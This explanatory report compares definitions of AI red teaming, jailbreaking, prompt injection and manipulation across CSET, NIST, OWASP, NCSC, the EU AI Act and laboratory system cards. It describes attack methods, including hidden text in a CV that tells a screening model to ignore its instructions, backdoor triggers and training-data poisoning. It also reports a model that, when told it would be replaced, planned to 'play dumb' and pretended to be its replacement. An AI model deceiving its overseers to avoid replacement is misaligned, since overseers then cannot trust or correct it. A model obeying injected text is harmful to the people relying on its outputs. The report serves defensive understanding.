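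Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, took a sceptical view in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023). She noted that contest participants had mostly coaxed models into behaving badly, which some experts considered closer to stress testing than to cyber red teaming. A real attacker might steal the model, or plant a backdoor that makes it misbehave when given a trigger word. Ji hoped that future contests would let the hackers in the audience "do what they do best".

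The event did have a conventional security problem. The contest website had trouble with the convention's crowded network, and a hasty repair put users' email addresses and passwords into URLs. AI Village's own security logs then contained the passwords, and AI Village had to delete them. A cyber red team hired to assess the event would have been very interested in this problem, but contestants could not earn points for finding it.

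The board also mixed findings that need different kinds of proof. A grader can check whether a credit card number appears on the screen, but bias is harder to grade. In a trial run at Howard University, Cattell could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that one person could sort the submissions but that final grades needed more than one grader.

According to *To Err is AI* (2024), the organisers of the 2024 event moved closer to security and set out to learn from its reporting culture. Participants tested a single model and reported behaviour that significantly violated its model card, the document that sets out how it should behave. They also had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce the bad output, so a single instance was not enough. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), most people there now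 used "AI red-teaming" as shorthand for adversarial testing by prompt, and treated an attack on the model's surrounding software as a different kind of evaluation. Most attendees with a cybersecurity background still took "red-teaming" to mean breaking into networks. CSET based this on talks and conversations at the convention, but it is fairly clear evidence that two groups at the same event used the term differently.

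### Does a red team need an adversary?

Cattell now considers his own event misnamed. He argues that much of what people call AI red teaming is either brand protection, which stops a chatbot from saying embarrassing things, or safety assessment, such as bias testing. In his view neither is red teaming, because neither involves an adversary.

The term matters because the presence of an adversary determines the method. Someone imitating an attacker looks for a single way in, because an attacker needs only one. Bias usually arises without an attacker. A hiring model may mark down women's applications even though the applicants have done nothing unusual. Testers need to know how often this happens across ordinary applications, and one sexist sentence provoked by a cunning prompt is poor evidence of that. A team trained to think like attackers could also overlook an innocent request such as "good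 nurses". A company that calls its bias test red teaming may therefore choose the wrong people and the wrong procedure for it.

History partly supports a broad use of the term "red teaming", since the Fort Leavenworth tradition did not require anyone to play the enemy. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 defined the term broadly enough to include discriminatory outputs. Participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, but CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) records a dissenting view that the term now includes safety testing in which nobody emulates an attacker. In ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, Chowdhury argues that public exercises bring in more perspectives than a typical professional red team. A professional team can look only for harms it can imagine,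 and Cattell's difficulty with the Howard submissions suggests this is a real limit.

There is also a practical argument for the name, since eight developers and the White House supported something called a red team, and fewer of them might have supported a public bias audit. But these arguments are mostly reasons to do the work, whatever it is called.

Sinha and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Feffer study, want red teaming to still involve an adversary but cover a broader target.

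1. The defining feature of red teaming is that it emulates an adversary.
2. Real attackers take the easiest route and do not care whether it runs through a model or through ordinary software.
3. Most AI products consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software.
4. A team that tests only the model, or only the software, therefore fails to emulate a real attacker.

They conclude that AI red teaming should be a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. As evidence that the two are now separate, they cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described planning with the host beforehand, scanning for weaknesses or exploiting conventional software. However, published papers are an imperfect guide to what working teams do, and companies such as Google have described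 AI red teams that also try to steal models.

Opponents of a merger say that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that the wrong structure could stifle a young field. Many AI flaws have no known fix, whereas programmers can often repair ordinary software with a small change to the code. Sinha and colleagues answer that security engineers already use layers of defence to manage unfixable flaws, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. They also think AI developers would benefit from security's practice of disclosing flaws. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

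The argument is convincing for theft, sabotage and misuse, but less so for mental health and other social harms, which Sinha and colleagues would let a cyber red team handle with advice from psychologists or sociologists. If a chatbot gives bad advice to a distressed teenager, it is unclear whom the team should emulate. Either adversary emulation is not the defining feature of red teaming or, as Cattell would say, this work belongs to another discipline.

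Majumdar and colleagues think both the security and the AI versions are too narrow. They see red teaming as a critical-thinking exercise that has shrunk to testing finished models. They would start it before a model exists, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue through seven stages until the system is retired. Lawyers, managers and specialists in the relevant field would take part. For example, if a hospital planned a chatbot to decide which patients a doctor should see first, testers could spend months making its answers more reliable without anyone asking whether a chatbot should make that decision.

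The historical part of this case is weaker than the practical part. Majumdar and colleagues themselves say that the Prussian and Cold War exercises imitated an enemy, and that the school at Fort Leavenworth came much later. Critical thinking is therefore probably the later of red teaming's two traditions. The hospital would still benefit from asking the question. But if red teaming includes every challenge to a project's purpose, design and incentives, it becomes hard to distinguish from good management, and a team can't easily tell when it has finished.

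### What the laboratories call red teaming in 2026

OpenAI now uses software to do much of the attacker's work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that helps train and test models. One test uses a fixed set of prompts that such attackers wrote against earlier models. In another, the attacker adapts to the model's replies over several turns. OpenAI allows the attacker *n* attempts and counts the defence as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of them.

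That rule reflects how security practitioners view a failure rate. A model that resists each attempt with probability *p* resists *n* independent attempts with probability *pⁿ*. If *p* is 99%, the model would resist all of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time. People still take part in red teaming, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions both internal and external red-teaming, but its phrase "internal red-teaming attackers" no longer has to refer to staff.

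Anthropic's documents show a similar pattern. A June 2026 system card puts external red teaming in its section on prompt injection, an attack in which an AI application treats untrusted text as an instruction. It covers political bias and malicious influence campaigns elsewhere. Anthropic also reports internal and external red teaming of the safeguards meant to stop its Fable 5 model from helping with cyberattacks. Another of its system cards includes results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, listed as "Agent Red Teaming".

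Judging by their section headings, which are weak evidence of how staff think, both laboratories now use the term mainly for attacks on a model's safeguards. This is narrower than the usage on the DEF CON board, where bias earned the higher score. It involves an adversary, as Cattell's usage does, but the usual target is still the model and its safeguards rather than the company that runs it.

### Four activities and what a reader may conclude

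The table applies five definitions to four activities. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, since no supporter of any definition has ruled on all four activities.

| What red teaming requires | Automated prompt benchmark | Bias audit by volunteers | Attempt to steal model weights | Rehearsal of an election influence campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adversary (Cattell) | No, if it only replays fixed prompts | No | Yes | Yes |
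| Cyber practice extended to AI (Sinha and colleagues) | A tool for a red team | Only within a wider exercise | Yes | Only if an AI system is among the targets |
| Critical thinking about a whole project (Majumdar and colleagues) | No | In part | In part | Yes, if it questions the officials' plans |
| Adversarial prompting (common usage at DEF CON 2024) | Yes | Yes, if they try to provoke bias | No | No |
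| Any structured search for flaws in an AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if an AI system is among the targets |

No activity has an unqualified yes in every row. The attempt to steal weights comes closest, but it falls outside the usage that CSET found most common among people who discuss AI red teaming.

Under any of these definitions, "this model was red-teamed" means only that someone tested the model. It doesn't specify what the testers found or whether anyone fixed it. One outsourced tester told Ren and colleagues that managers had been furious about his team's attacks and ordered it to stop because they wanted the blue team to win. His client could still have said truthfully that the system had been red-teamed. CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness, but not that it has none.

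If the red teaming was an automated benchmark, the results show how the model did on those prompts and perhaps how it compares with other models. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, a survey of 23 tools, reports that benchmark tools replay a fixed set of prompts built around a fixed threat model. They may therefore miss what happens when an attacker adapts. A benchmark of attempts to extract private data also does not test whether the model will delete files by mistake.

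A volunteer bias audit can show that a model produces certain biased outputs. It can show how often ordinary users encounter them only if the volunteers' prompts resemble ordinary use, and prompts written to score points probably don't. If the volunteers found nothing, readers would also want to know who they were and which languages they tried.

A red team's failure to steal the model's weights supports the most definite conclusion, because the team either reaches that goal or doesn't. If the team worked for a month with the skills and budget of a criminal gang, the developer has some reason to think that a similar gang would struggle. The failure is much weaker evidence that a foreign intelligence service or an employee who already has access would struggle, and it is no evidence that the model treats job applicants fairly.

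The election rehearsal tests how people respond. It may show how long officials took to notice a forged announcement that polling stations had closed, and whether local journalists knew whom to call. A developer who writes that a model "was red-teamed for election interference" more likely means that testers asked it to write such announcements and counted how often it refused. An election official could think this means someone had rehearsed the response, and put off organising her own rehearsal.

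## Jailbreak and prompt injection

Much of what AI developers call red teaming is a search for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Both terms come from elsewhere in computing. Phone owners were jailbreaking their handsets about fifteen years before anyone jailbroke a chatbot, and prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases. People who know the older meanings can easily assume that the newer ones are more similar to them than they are.

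### Jailbreaking a phone and jailbreaking a model

Apple designed the iPhone to run only software it had approved. Soon after the 2007 launch, owners found flaws that let them remove this restriction, and they called doing so jailbreaking. AI users borrowed the word (Physea Labs, *What is an LLM jailbreak*, 2026). For LLMs, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its guardrails should prevent. Both kinds of jailbreak get around limits set by a manufacturer, but they have little else in common.

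People who jailbreak phones own them and mostly risk their own property. People who jailbreak a chatbot are usually customers of a system that runs on the developer's computers. The limits they evade may exist to protect others, such as the intended victim of a user who asks how to poison someone.

Phone and chatbot jailbreaks also bypass different things. A phone runs a program only if it has a digital signature. The check is ordinary code, so a jailbreaker has to find a programming error that lets her get around it. A chatbot may have some ordinary filters too, but its refusals are largely habits the model learned in training, not rules written in code. (US copyright officials have had to consider whether getting past such habits is like breaking a digital lock.) In the March 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST gives two reasons why these habits fail. Safety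 training can conflict with the training that taught the model to follow instructions, or a request can take a form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover.

Jailbreaking a phone changes it, giving the owner control that lasts until she installs an update or, with some methods, restarts the phone. Jailbreaking a chatbot by prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The effect usually ends with the conversation, and the next customer gets the same model with the same guardrails. Jailbreaking a phone is more like downloading a model's weights and training the model further to remove its refusals, since that copy stays changed. NIST calls this "fine-tuning circumvention" and lists it separately from jailbreaking.

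Apple can usually correct the faulty code, and phones that install the correction can no longer be jailbroken that way. One exception is a flaw that a researcher published in 2019, which no software update could remove because it was in start-up code built into the chips of several generations of iPhone. A company that hosts a chatbot can update it for every customer at once, but it has no faulty line of code to correct. It trains the model against known jailbreaks and users find new ones, a cycle that IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls an arms race. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, likewise advises that preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to a model's training and safety mechanisms.

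A security engineer who reads that researchers "jailbroke" a bank's chatbot might think they had taken lasting control of it and put other customers in danger. Someone who knows only the chatbot sense of the word might not see why a company would ban jailbroken phones from its network.

### Willison's distinction

Simon Willison, a software developer, coined "prompt injection" in 2022, after Riley Goodside publicised attacks on applications built on the language model GPT-3. By March 2024, Willison (2024) was complaining on his blog that people kept using the term to mean jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his distinction. Prompt injection is a class of attacks on applications that works by joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt written by the developer. Willison doesn't count an attack as prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted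 text have been joined. Jailbreaking is a class of attacks on the safety filters built into the model.

Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) gives the example of a website that recommends books. The developer's prompt tells the model to recommend a book for the following person, and the site adds whatever the visitor types about himself. If he types an instruction instead, the model may follow it. On Willison's definition this is prompt injection, even if the instruction is as harmless as writing a poem about cheese. If he persuades a model that has no developer's prompt to give weapon instructions, this is jailbreaking but not prompt injection, because his input isn't added to a developer's instructions.

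The difference affects who can address the problem. The website's developer can limit what the site does with the model's output, but only someone who can retrain the model can change what it refuses. A developer who thinks prompt injection is another word for jailbreaking may leave the whole problem to the model's maker.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap more in practice than their definitions suggest. Commercial chatbots usually have a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer puts ahead of the user's messages, so someone who jailbreaks one is also adding untrusted text to trusted text. A single attack can meet both of Willison's definitions, because he defines prompt injection by how the text reaches the model and jailbreaking by which defence it defeats. IBM similarly says that the two techniques are distinct but that each can help with the other.

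Sander Schulhoff, who wrote the Learn Prompting article, organised HackAPrompt, a large competition in attacking models by prompt. He had always thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. When he wrote the paper on the competition, he found no clear, agreed definitions, so he relied on what he took to be the community's consensus. He changed his mind after an argument on X about whether Goodside's new invisible-text attack counted as prompt injection. Willison explained his distinction there, and Schulhoff now calls his own earlier definitions "overly simplified". His account is better evidence than most complaints about terminology because he is a specialist reporting a mistake in his own published work. He does not say that different definitions would have changed any of the competition's findings.

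### How NIST and OWASP classify the two

In the January 2024 edition of its taxonomy, NIST (2024) defined direct prompt injection as text that a user injects to alter a model's behaviour. An injection intended for abuse, such as producing propaganda or malware, was "also called a jailbreak". The definition did not require the model to have a developer's prompt, so it covered attacks on a model that was not part of an application. That same month, Willison (2024) objected in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that NIST had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection.

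The 2025 edition comes close to his view, though the change may have had nothing to do with his complaint. It introduces a wider category, the "direct prompting attack", for any attack that a system's main user makes through prompts. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. Prompt injection now requires untrusted input to be combined with a prompt from a more trusted party. The revision is incomplete, as one diagram still puts prompt injection and jailbreaking under a single label. The advice on defending against direct prompting attacks also calls them "direct prompt injections", while recommending training that makes jailbreaks harder.

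OWASP has changed less. The 2023 edition of its *LLM01* described direct prompt injections as "also known as 'jailbreaking'". The 2025 edition acknowledges that people often use the terms interchangeably, but still classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection that makes a model disregard its safety protocols entirely. It also cites a catalogue of attacks from the research organisation MITRE, which lists LLM jailbreaks under their own entry number. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, the August 2026 edition still treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection.

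OWASP can include jailbreaks because it defines prompt injection by its effect, as any input that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways, even if nobody intended an attack. In one of its examples, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know this asks an LLM to improve her CV for the job and triggers the instruction.

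The table applies the definitions to four cases. The verdicts are inferences from the wording.

| Case | Willison | NIST, 2024 | NIST, 2025 | OWASP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user persuades a model with no developer's prompt to give weapon instructions | Jailbreak only | Both | Jailbreak only | Both |
| Hidden text in a CV gets a screening model to approve it | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
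| Hidden text on a web page makes an assistant defy its safety training and produce hate speech for a user who wanted a summary | Both | Prompt injection only | Prompt injection only | Both |
| Text that nobody meant as an attack changes a model's behaviour | Neither | Neither | Neither | Prompt injection |

Even Willison does not keep strictly to his definition in the last case, since one post in Willison, in *Prompt injection*, a series on his blog, has the title "Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications". (RAG applications look up documents and add them to the prompt.)

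This dispute is largely among people who work on software security, so it does not follow the usual line between AI researchers and security practitioners. It could have practical effects because many organisations use OWASP's list. OWASP (2026) counted over 10,000 downloads of the new edition in its first 48 hours, and Respan reports that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's guidance as a baseline. A supplier that had tested its product only for jailbreaks could tell a buyer that it had tested for prompt injection. That would be true under OWASP's definition, but the buyer might take it to mean that a malicious email could not hijack the product.

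### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

Willison chose the name because the attack reminded him of SQL injection, in which a program also joins untrusted text to trusted text. Both editions of NIST's taxonomy make the same comparison. On 8 December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous.

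SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A shop's website might build a command by adding whatever name a customer types to the words "find the orders of". An attacker can type something that the database will read as the end of the name and the start of another command, and may get a copy of every customer's records. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately as a value. The database then treats whatever the attacker types as a name to search for. This works because a database handles instructions and data differently, as David C explains. The database engine carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in a query.

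His example for LLMs is a recruiter's system. The developer instructs a model to score CVs against the requirements, and the program then adds each candidate's CV to these instructions. One candidate uses text hidden from human readers to tell the model to disregard its instructions and approve him for interview. If the model does so, it has treated his data as an instruction, as the shop's database did. Security people call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the system himself.

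The resemblance ends when the developer looks for a fix. An LLM repeatedly predicts the next token, a short piece of a word, from all the tokens so far. The recruiter's instruction, the candidate's work history and his hidden sentence form a single sequence, with no separate channel for commands. Developers can try to detect suspicious text, mark the CV as data, or train the model to give priority to the recruiter. David C recommends some of these measures because they make attacks harder. But he describes them all as attempts to impose a distinction between commands and data on a technology that has none, and he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

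David C wrote the warning partly because of conversations with other security professionals. He noticed that many who had experience with web applications wrongly assumed prompt injection was conceptually similar to SQL injection. The mistake is natural, since decades of work had taught them that injection flaws have a proper fix. A team that expects the same of prompt injection may buy a filter, consider the problem solved and connect the model to the company's email. He tells readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. His remark is a participant's evidence that the term was misread, but he does not name a system that somebody designed badly as a result. The shared word "injection" may also not be entirely to blame, because the two attacks do have a similar cause.

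David C suggests treating an LLM instead as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its special privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. David C adds "inherently" because he thinks the risk in an LLM cannot be removed, so the developer has to limit the damage. He cites a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model which reads somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should not have access to the company's internal tools, because the strangers would not be given access. Ordinary code should enforce these limits, so that they do not depend on the model's judgement. He also advises logging failed attempts to use tools, since attackers often need several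 tries. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for an LLM.

The new name directs attention to what the model has permission to do, which is useful for an assistant that can send money or delete files. It is less useful for his own example. The screening model can do harm without special privileges, because its ordinary job is to give scores and the candidate wants a high one. A recruiter could take away all the model's tools and still interview the wrong people. She would have to check the scores, for instance by having a colleague read a sample of the CVs.

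OWASP's 2026 edition gives similar advice to David C's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the edition's advice is that developers should assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and should constrain what the model can do. OWASP's volunteers also classified 6,639 real incidents. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on that count alone, but practitioners voted it the greatest risk. According to the report, this is because teams defend against it so strenuously that few clean cases reach public databases. Another possibility is that the people who run those databases do not record every jailbreak or injection as a vulnerability.

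### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

Strictly speaking, a jailbreak is an exploit, a means of attack. People disagree about whether a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks is a vulnerability in the security sense. The answer can decide whether a finding gets an official identifier, and the question also comes up in companies' bug-bounty rules, which determine who gets paid. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, has treated at least some cases as vulnerabilities. In 2025 it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a numbered vulnerability note of the kind it issues for faulty software. But in a statement that CERT/CC published, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described an attack on its model as a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability".

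The argument that it is a vulnerability has three premises.

1. The system has a security policy, because its developer has decided what it must not produce and has added guardrails to enforce that decision.
2. The jailbreak breaks the policy.
3. The attacker gains something that the policy would have denied him.

Critics of the first premise reply that a rule about content is not a security policy, since a chatbot can write an obscene poem without any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* similarly argues that adversarial prompts look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the definition used by CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. NIST's taxonomy can support either side. It lists "misuse enablement", which means circumventing an owner's restrictions, among an attacker's possible goals, but as a fourth category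 added to the traditional three. The premise is weakest for downloaded models. The user runs the model on her own computer, much as a phone owner has her own handset, and it isn't obvious that the developer's policy still applies.

One objection to the second premise, which seems the weakest of the three, is that nothing was broken. The user typed text into a text box, and the model predicted what came next, as it always does. On this view, refusals were only ever a tendency, so an occasional failure is normal behaviour and not a breach. But a vulnerability is a weakness, and unreliable enforcement is a fairly clear example of one. If a lock opens for one wrong key in a thousand, a burglar who uses that key has still entered the house without permission.

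The third premise is often false. Many successful jailbreaks produce something embarrassing, or information the user could have found in a library, which is one reason a count of jailbreaks is a poor measure of danger. DeepSeek's reply also depended partly on whether any information had leaked. However, the definition of a vulnerability does not require the attacker to profit. Someone who crashes a hospital's website may gain nothing, and security engineers would still call the flaw a vulnerability. The attacker's gain matters more to how serious a flaw is than to whether it exists. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues for standard severity scores modeled on CVSS, the scale practitioners use for ordinary software. Such scores would let a company rank a jailbreak that yields a rude poem far below one that yields working help with a cyberattack.

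There is a fairly good case for calling a jailbreak a vulnerability when a company hosts the model, has published its rules and has tried to enforce them. The case is much weaker for a downloaded model. Even for a hosted model, the word could mislead a security team that expects an affected version number and a patch, because a jailbreak may work on several companies' models at once and have no lasting fix.

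Prompt injection fits the argument more easily, at least when an application holds something worth protecting. OWASP cites a 2024 CVE entry for an email assistant that let attackers inject prompts, read sensitive information and tamper with messages. The entry is compatible with NVIDIA's position because it covers an application, not a model. But a reader who followed OWASP in treating jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection might cite it as proof that jailbreaks are vulnerabilities, although it concerns access to someone's email and not a chatbot's refusals.

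## Manipulation, persuasion and deception

Security engineers would say that a job applicant who hides instructions in his CV manipulates the recruiter's AI model. Most philosophers would say that he can manipulate only the recruiter, because manipulation works on a person's judgement. An analyst of foreign propaganda would be interested only if a foreign power had organised applicants to do this, and an EU lawyer would ask whether anyone had suffered significant harm.

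### Five definitions

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, takes its definition of manipulation from philosophers who write about the ethics of influence. It defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal, offers reasons and evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the target's scrutiny. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, is a separate category.

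Akbulut and colleagues use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably, because they hold that manipulation always wrongs the person in one respect, whatever good comes of it. A doctor who shows a smoker the survival figures is persuading him rationally. If she instead tells him that his children will hate him unless he quits today, she is manipulating him, and Akbulut and colleagues would call this harmful even if he quits and lives longer.

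Philosophers disagree on the details. The title of a Michael Klenk paper that Akbulut and colleagues cite describes manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless". This is hard to reconcile with the word "deliberately", since a careless person may not be trying to bypass anyone's judgement. The difference matters for chatbots because it is easier to show that a chatbot takes no care over a user's reasoning than that it intends to subvert that reasoning.

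Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. The current text is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The ban on manipulation, in point (a), has four conditions.

1. Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system that employs subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
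2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting how a person or group behaves, by appreciably impairing their ability to decide in an informed way.
3. The people affected take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" seems to require intention, but the second condition also covers techniques that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. Point (b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines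 on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) place lawful persuasion outside the ban.

Lawmakers left both points unchanged when they amended the article in July 2026, but they added a second sense of "manipulate". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and those that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Here "manipulate" means to alter a picture or recording. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, these provisions have applied since 2 December 2026. Under another new paragraph, a system that "manipulates" intimate material without making it more revealing or changing the sexual acts it shows "shall not constitute manipulation". The preamble gives the example of brightening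 an existing picture. Someone who searches the article for its rules on manipulation will now find both senses, though few lawyers will confuse distorting a person's decision with retouching a photograph.

The third definition comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter includes "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The code defines this as the risk that a model will make it possible to strategically distort human behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The methods it lists are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. It particularly emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect.

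This definition concerns what a model makes possible and on what scale, so a developer can have a harmful manipulation risk to report before any manipulation has occurred. It also keeps persuasion among the risks signatories assess, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the categories its own framework tracks. Companies are still working out how to apply the definition. The signatories' taskforce spent part of its third meeting identifying harmful manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

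The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, treats manipulation as a feature of campaigns. It defines foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour is "manipulative in character", intentional and coordinated, and the actors may be states, non-state groups or their proxies, inside or outside their own territory. The definition is partly circular because it uses "manipulative" to define manipulation. In practice, analysts specify what the word means by cataloguing the tactics, techniques and procedures that operators use, a method also used in cybersecurity. The EEAS based its second annual report on 750 incidents it investigated over a year.

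The definition does not require false content or a change in anyone's beliefs. The EEAS even counts the suppression of critical voices among China's FIMI activities. Threats that stop a journalist from publishing may not change her mind, but the operators have still manipulated the supply of information by reducing what her readers see.

In security, manipulation means interfering with a system's data, inputs or components so that it behaves as the attacker wants. Bengio and colleagues use the word this way in a box on attacks against AI systems, where they describe prompt injection as manipulating a system through malicious inputs. They reserve "tampering" for interference with a system's development that alters its later behaviour, for instance by planting a backdoor or a hidden objective. (Some writers call attacks like these attacks on a model's "cognition".) The box comes only a few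 pages after a section on how AI manipulates people. The two meanings are easy to tell apart there because Bengio and colleagues say each time what is being manipulated, but readers might confuse them in a table of risks that lists only "manipulation".

### Where persuasion and deception fit

The definitions also differ on how persuasion relates to manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, so by their definition every manipulative chatbot is also persuasive. The Commission's guidelines contrast lawful persuasion with manipulation. The code treats persuasion as one means of harmful manipulation.

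If a company writes, "Our model is persuasive but not manipulative," a reader of the guidelines would find this reassuring. A reader of the code might conclude that the company had admitted to the capability it was supposed to assess. Akbulut and colleagues would understand the sentence but want to know how the company had distinguished persuasion from manipulation, since a test that only measures whether people change their minds cannot do so.

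Sources also differ on how deception relates to manipulation. Article 5 lists manipulative and deceptive techniques as alternatives. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as one form of manipulation, so a person can also manipulate without deceiving, for example by making someone feel guilty about something he really did. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that manipulation requires influencing a choice through some form of deception or trickery, though he finds that its meaning varies by field. In medicine it may mean undermining a patient's consent, in politics tricking voters, and in law inducing someone to act as he had not intended, for example by artificially inflating the price of a share.

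Earlier in the same paper, Krook defines manipulation much more broadly, as influencing a person's decisions or how they make them. That would include the doctor with her survival figures. He is writing about chatbots that have encouraged people to harm themselves or others, so the breadth isn't a problem for his examples, but it would make the definition a poor basis for a statute.

AI safety researchers also use "deception" to describe a model misleading the people who are supposed to control it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate their section on influence with a conversation in which researchers told a model to defend its goal at all costs and then suggested that they would replace it. The model wrote to itself that it might "play dumb", and then pretended to be its own replacement. Bengio and colleagues call this "deceptive-like behaviour", perhaps to avoid implying that the model had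 intentions. They print this example beside a phishing email and a conversation in which a model argued with someone who believed a conspiracy theory about the attacks of September 2001. All three examples involve influence over people, but a bank worried about phishing would need quite different defences from a laboratory worried about losing control of a model.

### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to five cases. The verdicts are inferences from the wording. For the code, they show whether a case falls within the risk that developers should assess.

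| Case | Akbulut and colleagues | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Code of practice | FIMI | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot moves voters with true facts for a hidden sponsor | Arguable, because the goal is hidden | Unlikely | Yes, at scale | Yes, if it belongs to a coordinated foreign campaign | No |
| Fake accounts amplify a true story | Probably | Unlikely | Only if a model makes it possible at scale | Yes, if foreign | Only if the accounts also mislead a ranking algorithm |
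| A chatbot flatters one user into a bad purchase | Yes, if the flattery is meant to get round her judgement | Only if the harm is significant | No, unless many users are at risk | No | No |
| Hidden text steers a recruiter's model | Not of the model; perhaps of the recruiter | No | No | No | Yes |
| An attacker poisons training data | Only if the model then manipulates people | Only if the model then meets the conditions | Only if the model then influences people at scale | Possibly, if a foreign actor wants chatbots to repeat its claims | Yes |

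Definitions classify the hidden sponsor's chatbot differently depending on whether they concern facts, motives or scale. Voters who hear only true statements can check them, which supports calling the conversation rational persuasion. But Akbulut and colleagues require a rational persuader to be open about the goal, and a voter would probably listen differently if she knew who was paying. Article 5 is harder to apply, because a prosecutor would have to show both that the concealment impaired the voter's decision and that a changed vote amounted to significant harm. The code avoids this difficulty because it lists persuasion among its means and large populations among its targets. For the EEAS, the sponsor's nationality and organisation matter more than what the chatbot wrote, so an identical chatbot working for a domestic party would fall outside FIMI.

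Another part of the AI Act classifies some election-related systems as high-risk, which subjects them to duties rather than a ban. EPD (2025), a network of democracy organisations, objects that this applies only to systems "intended" to influence elections. Intention is hard to prove for a system with several uses, so a tool for targeting political messages might not be covered. EPD welcomes the code's mention of harmful manipulation and democratic processes, but regrets that the rules for general-purpose models do not explicitly address influence on elections.

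Fake accounts can deceive readers about how many people care about a story, even if every post is accurate. Akbulut and colleagues would probably count this as manipulation, because it exploits the habit of judging a story's importance by its popularity. FIMI analysts designed their definition for such cases. Article 5 applies only if somebody uses an AI system to run the campaign and the readers' resulting decisions cause significant harm. A security engineer at a social network might also call it manipulation, but on the grounds that the accounts feed false signals to the algorithm that ranks posts.

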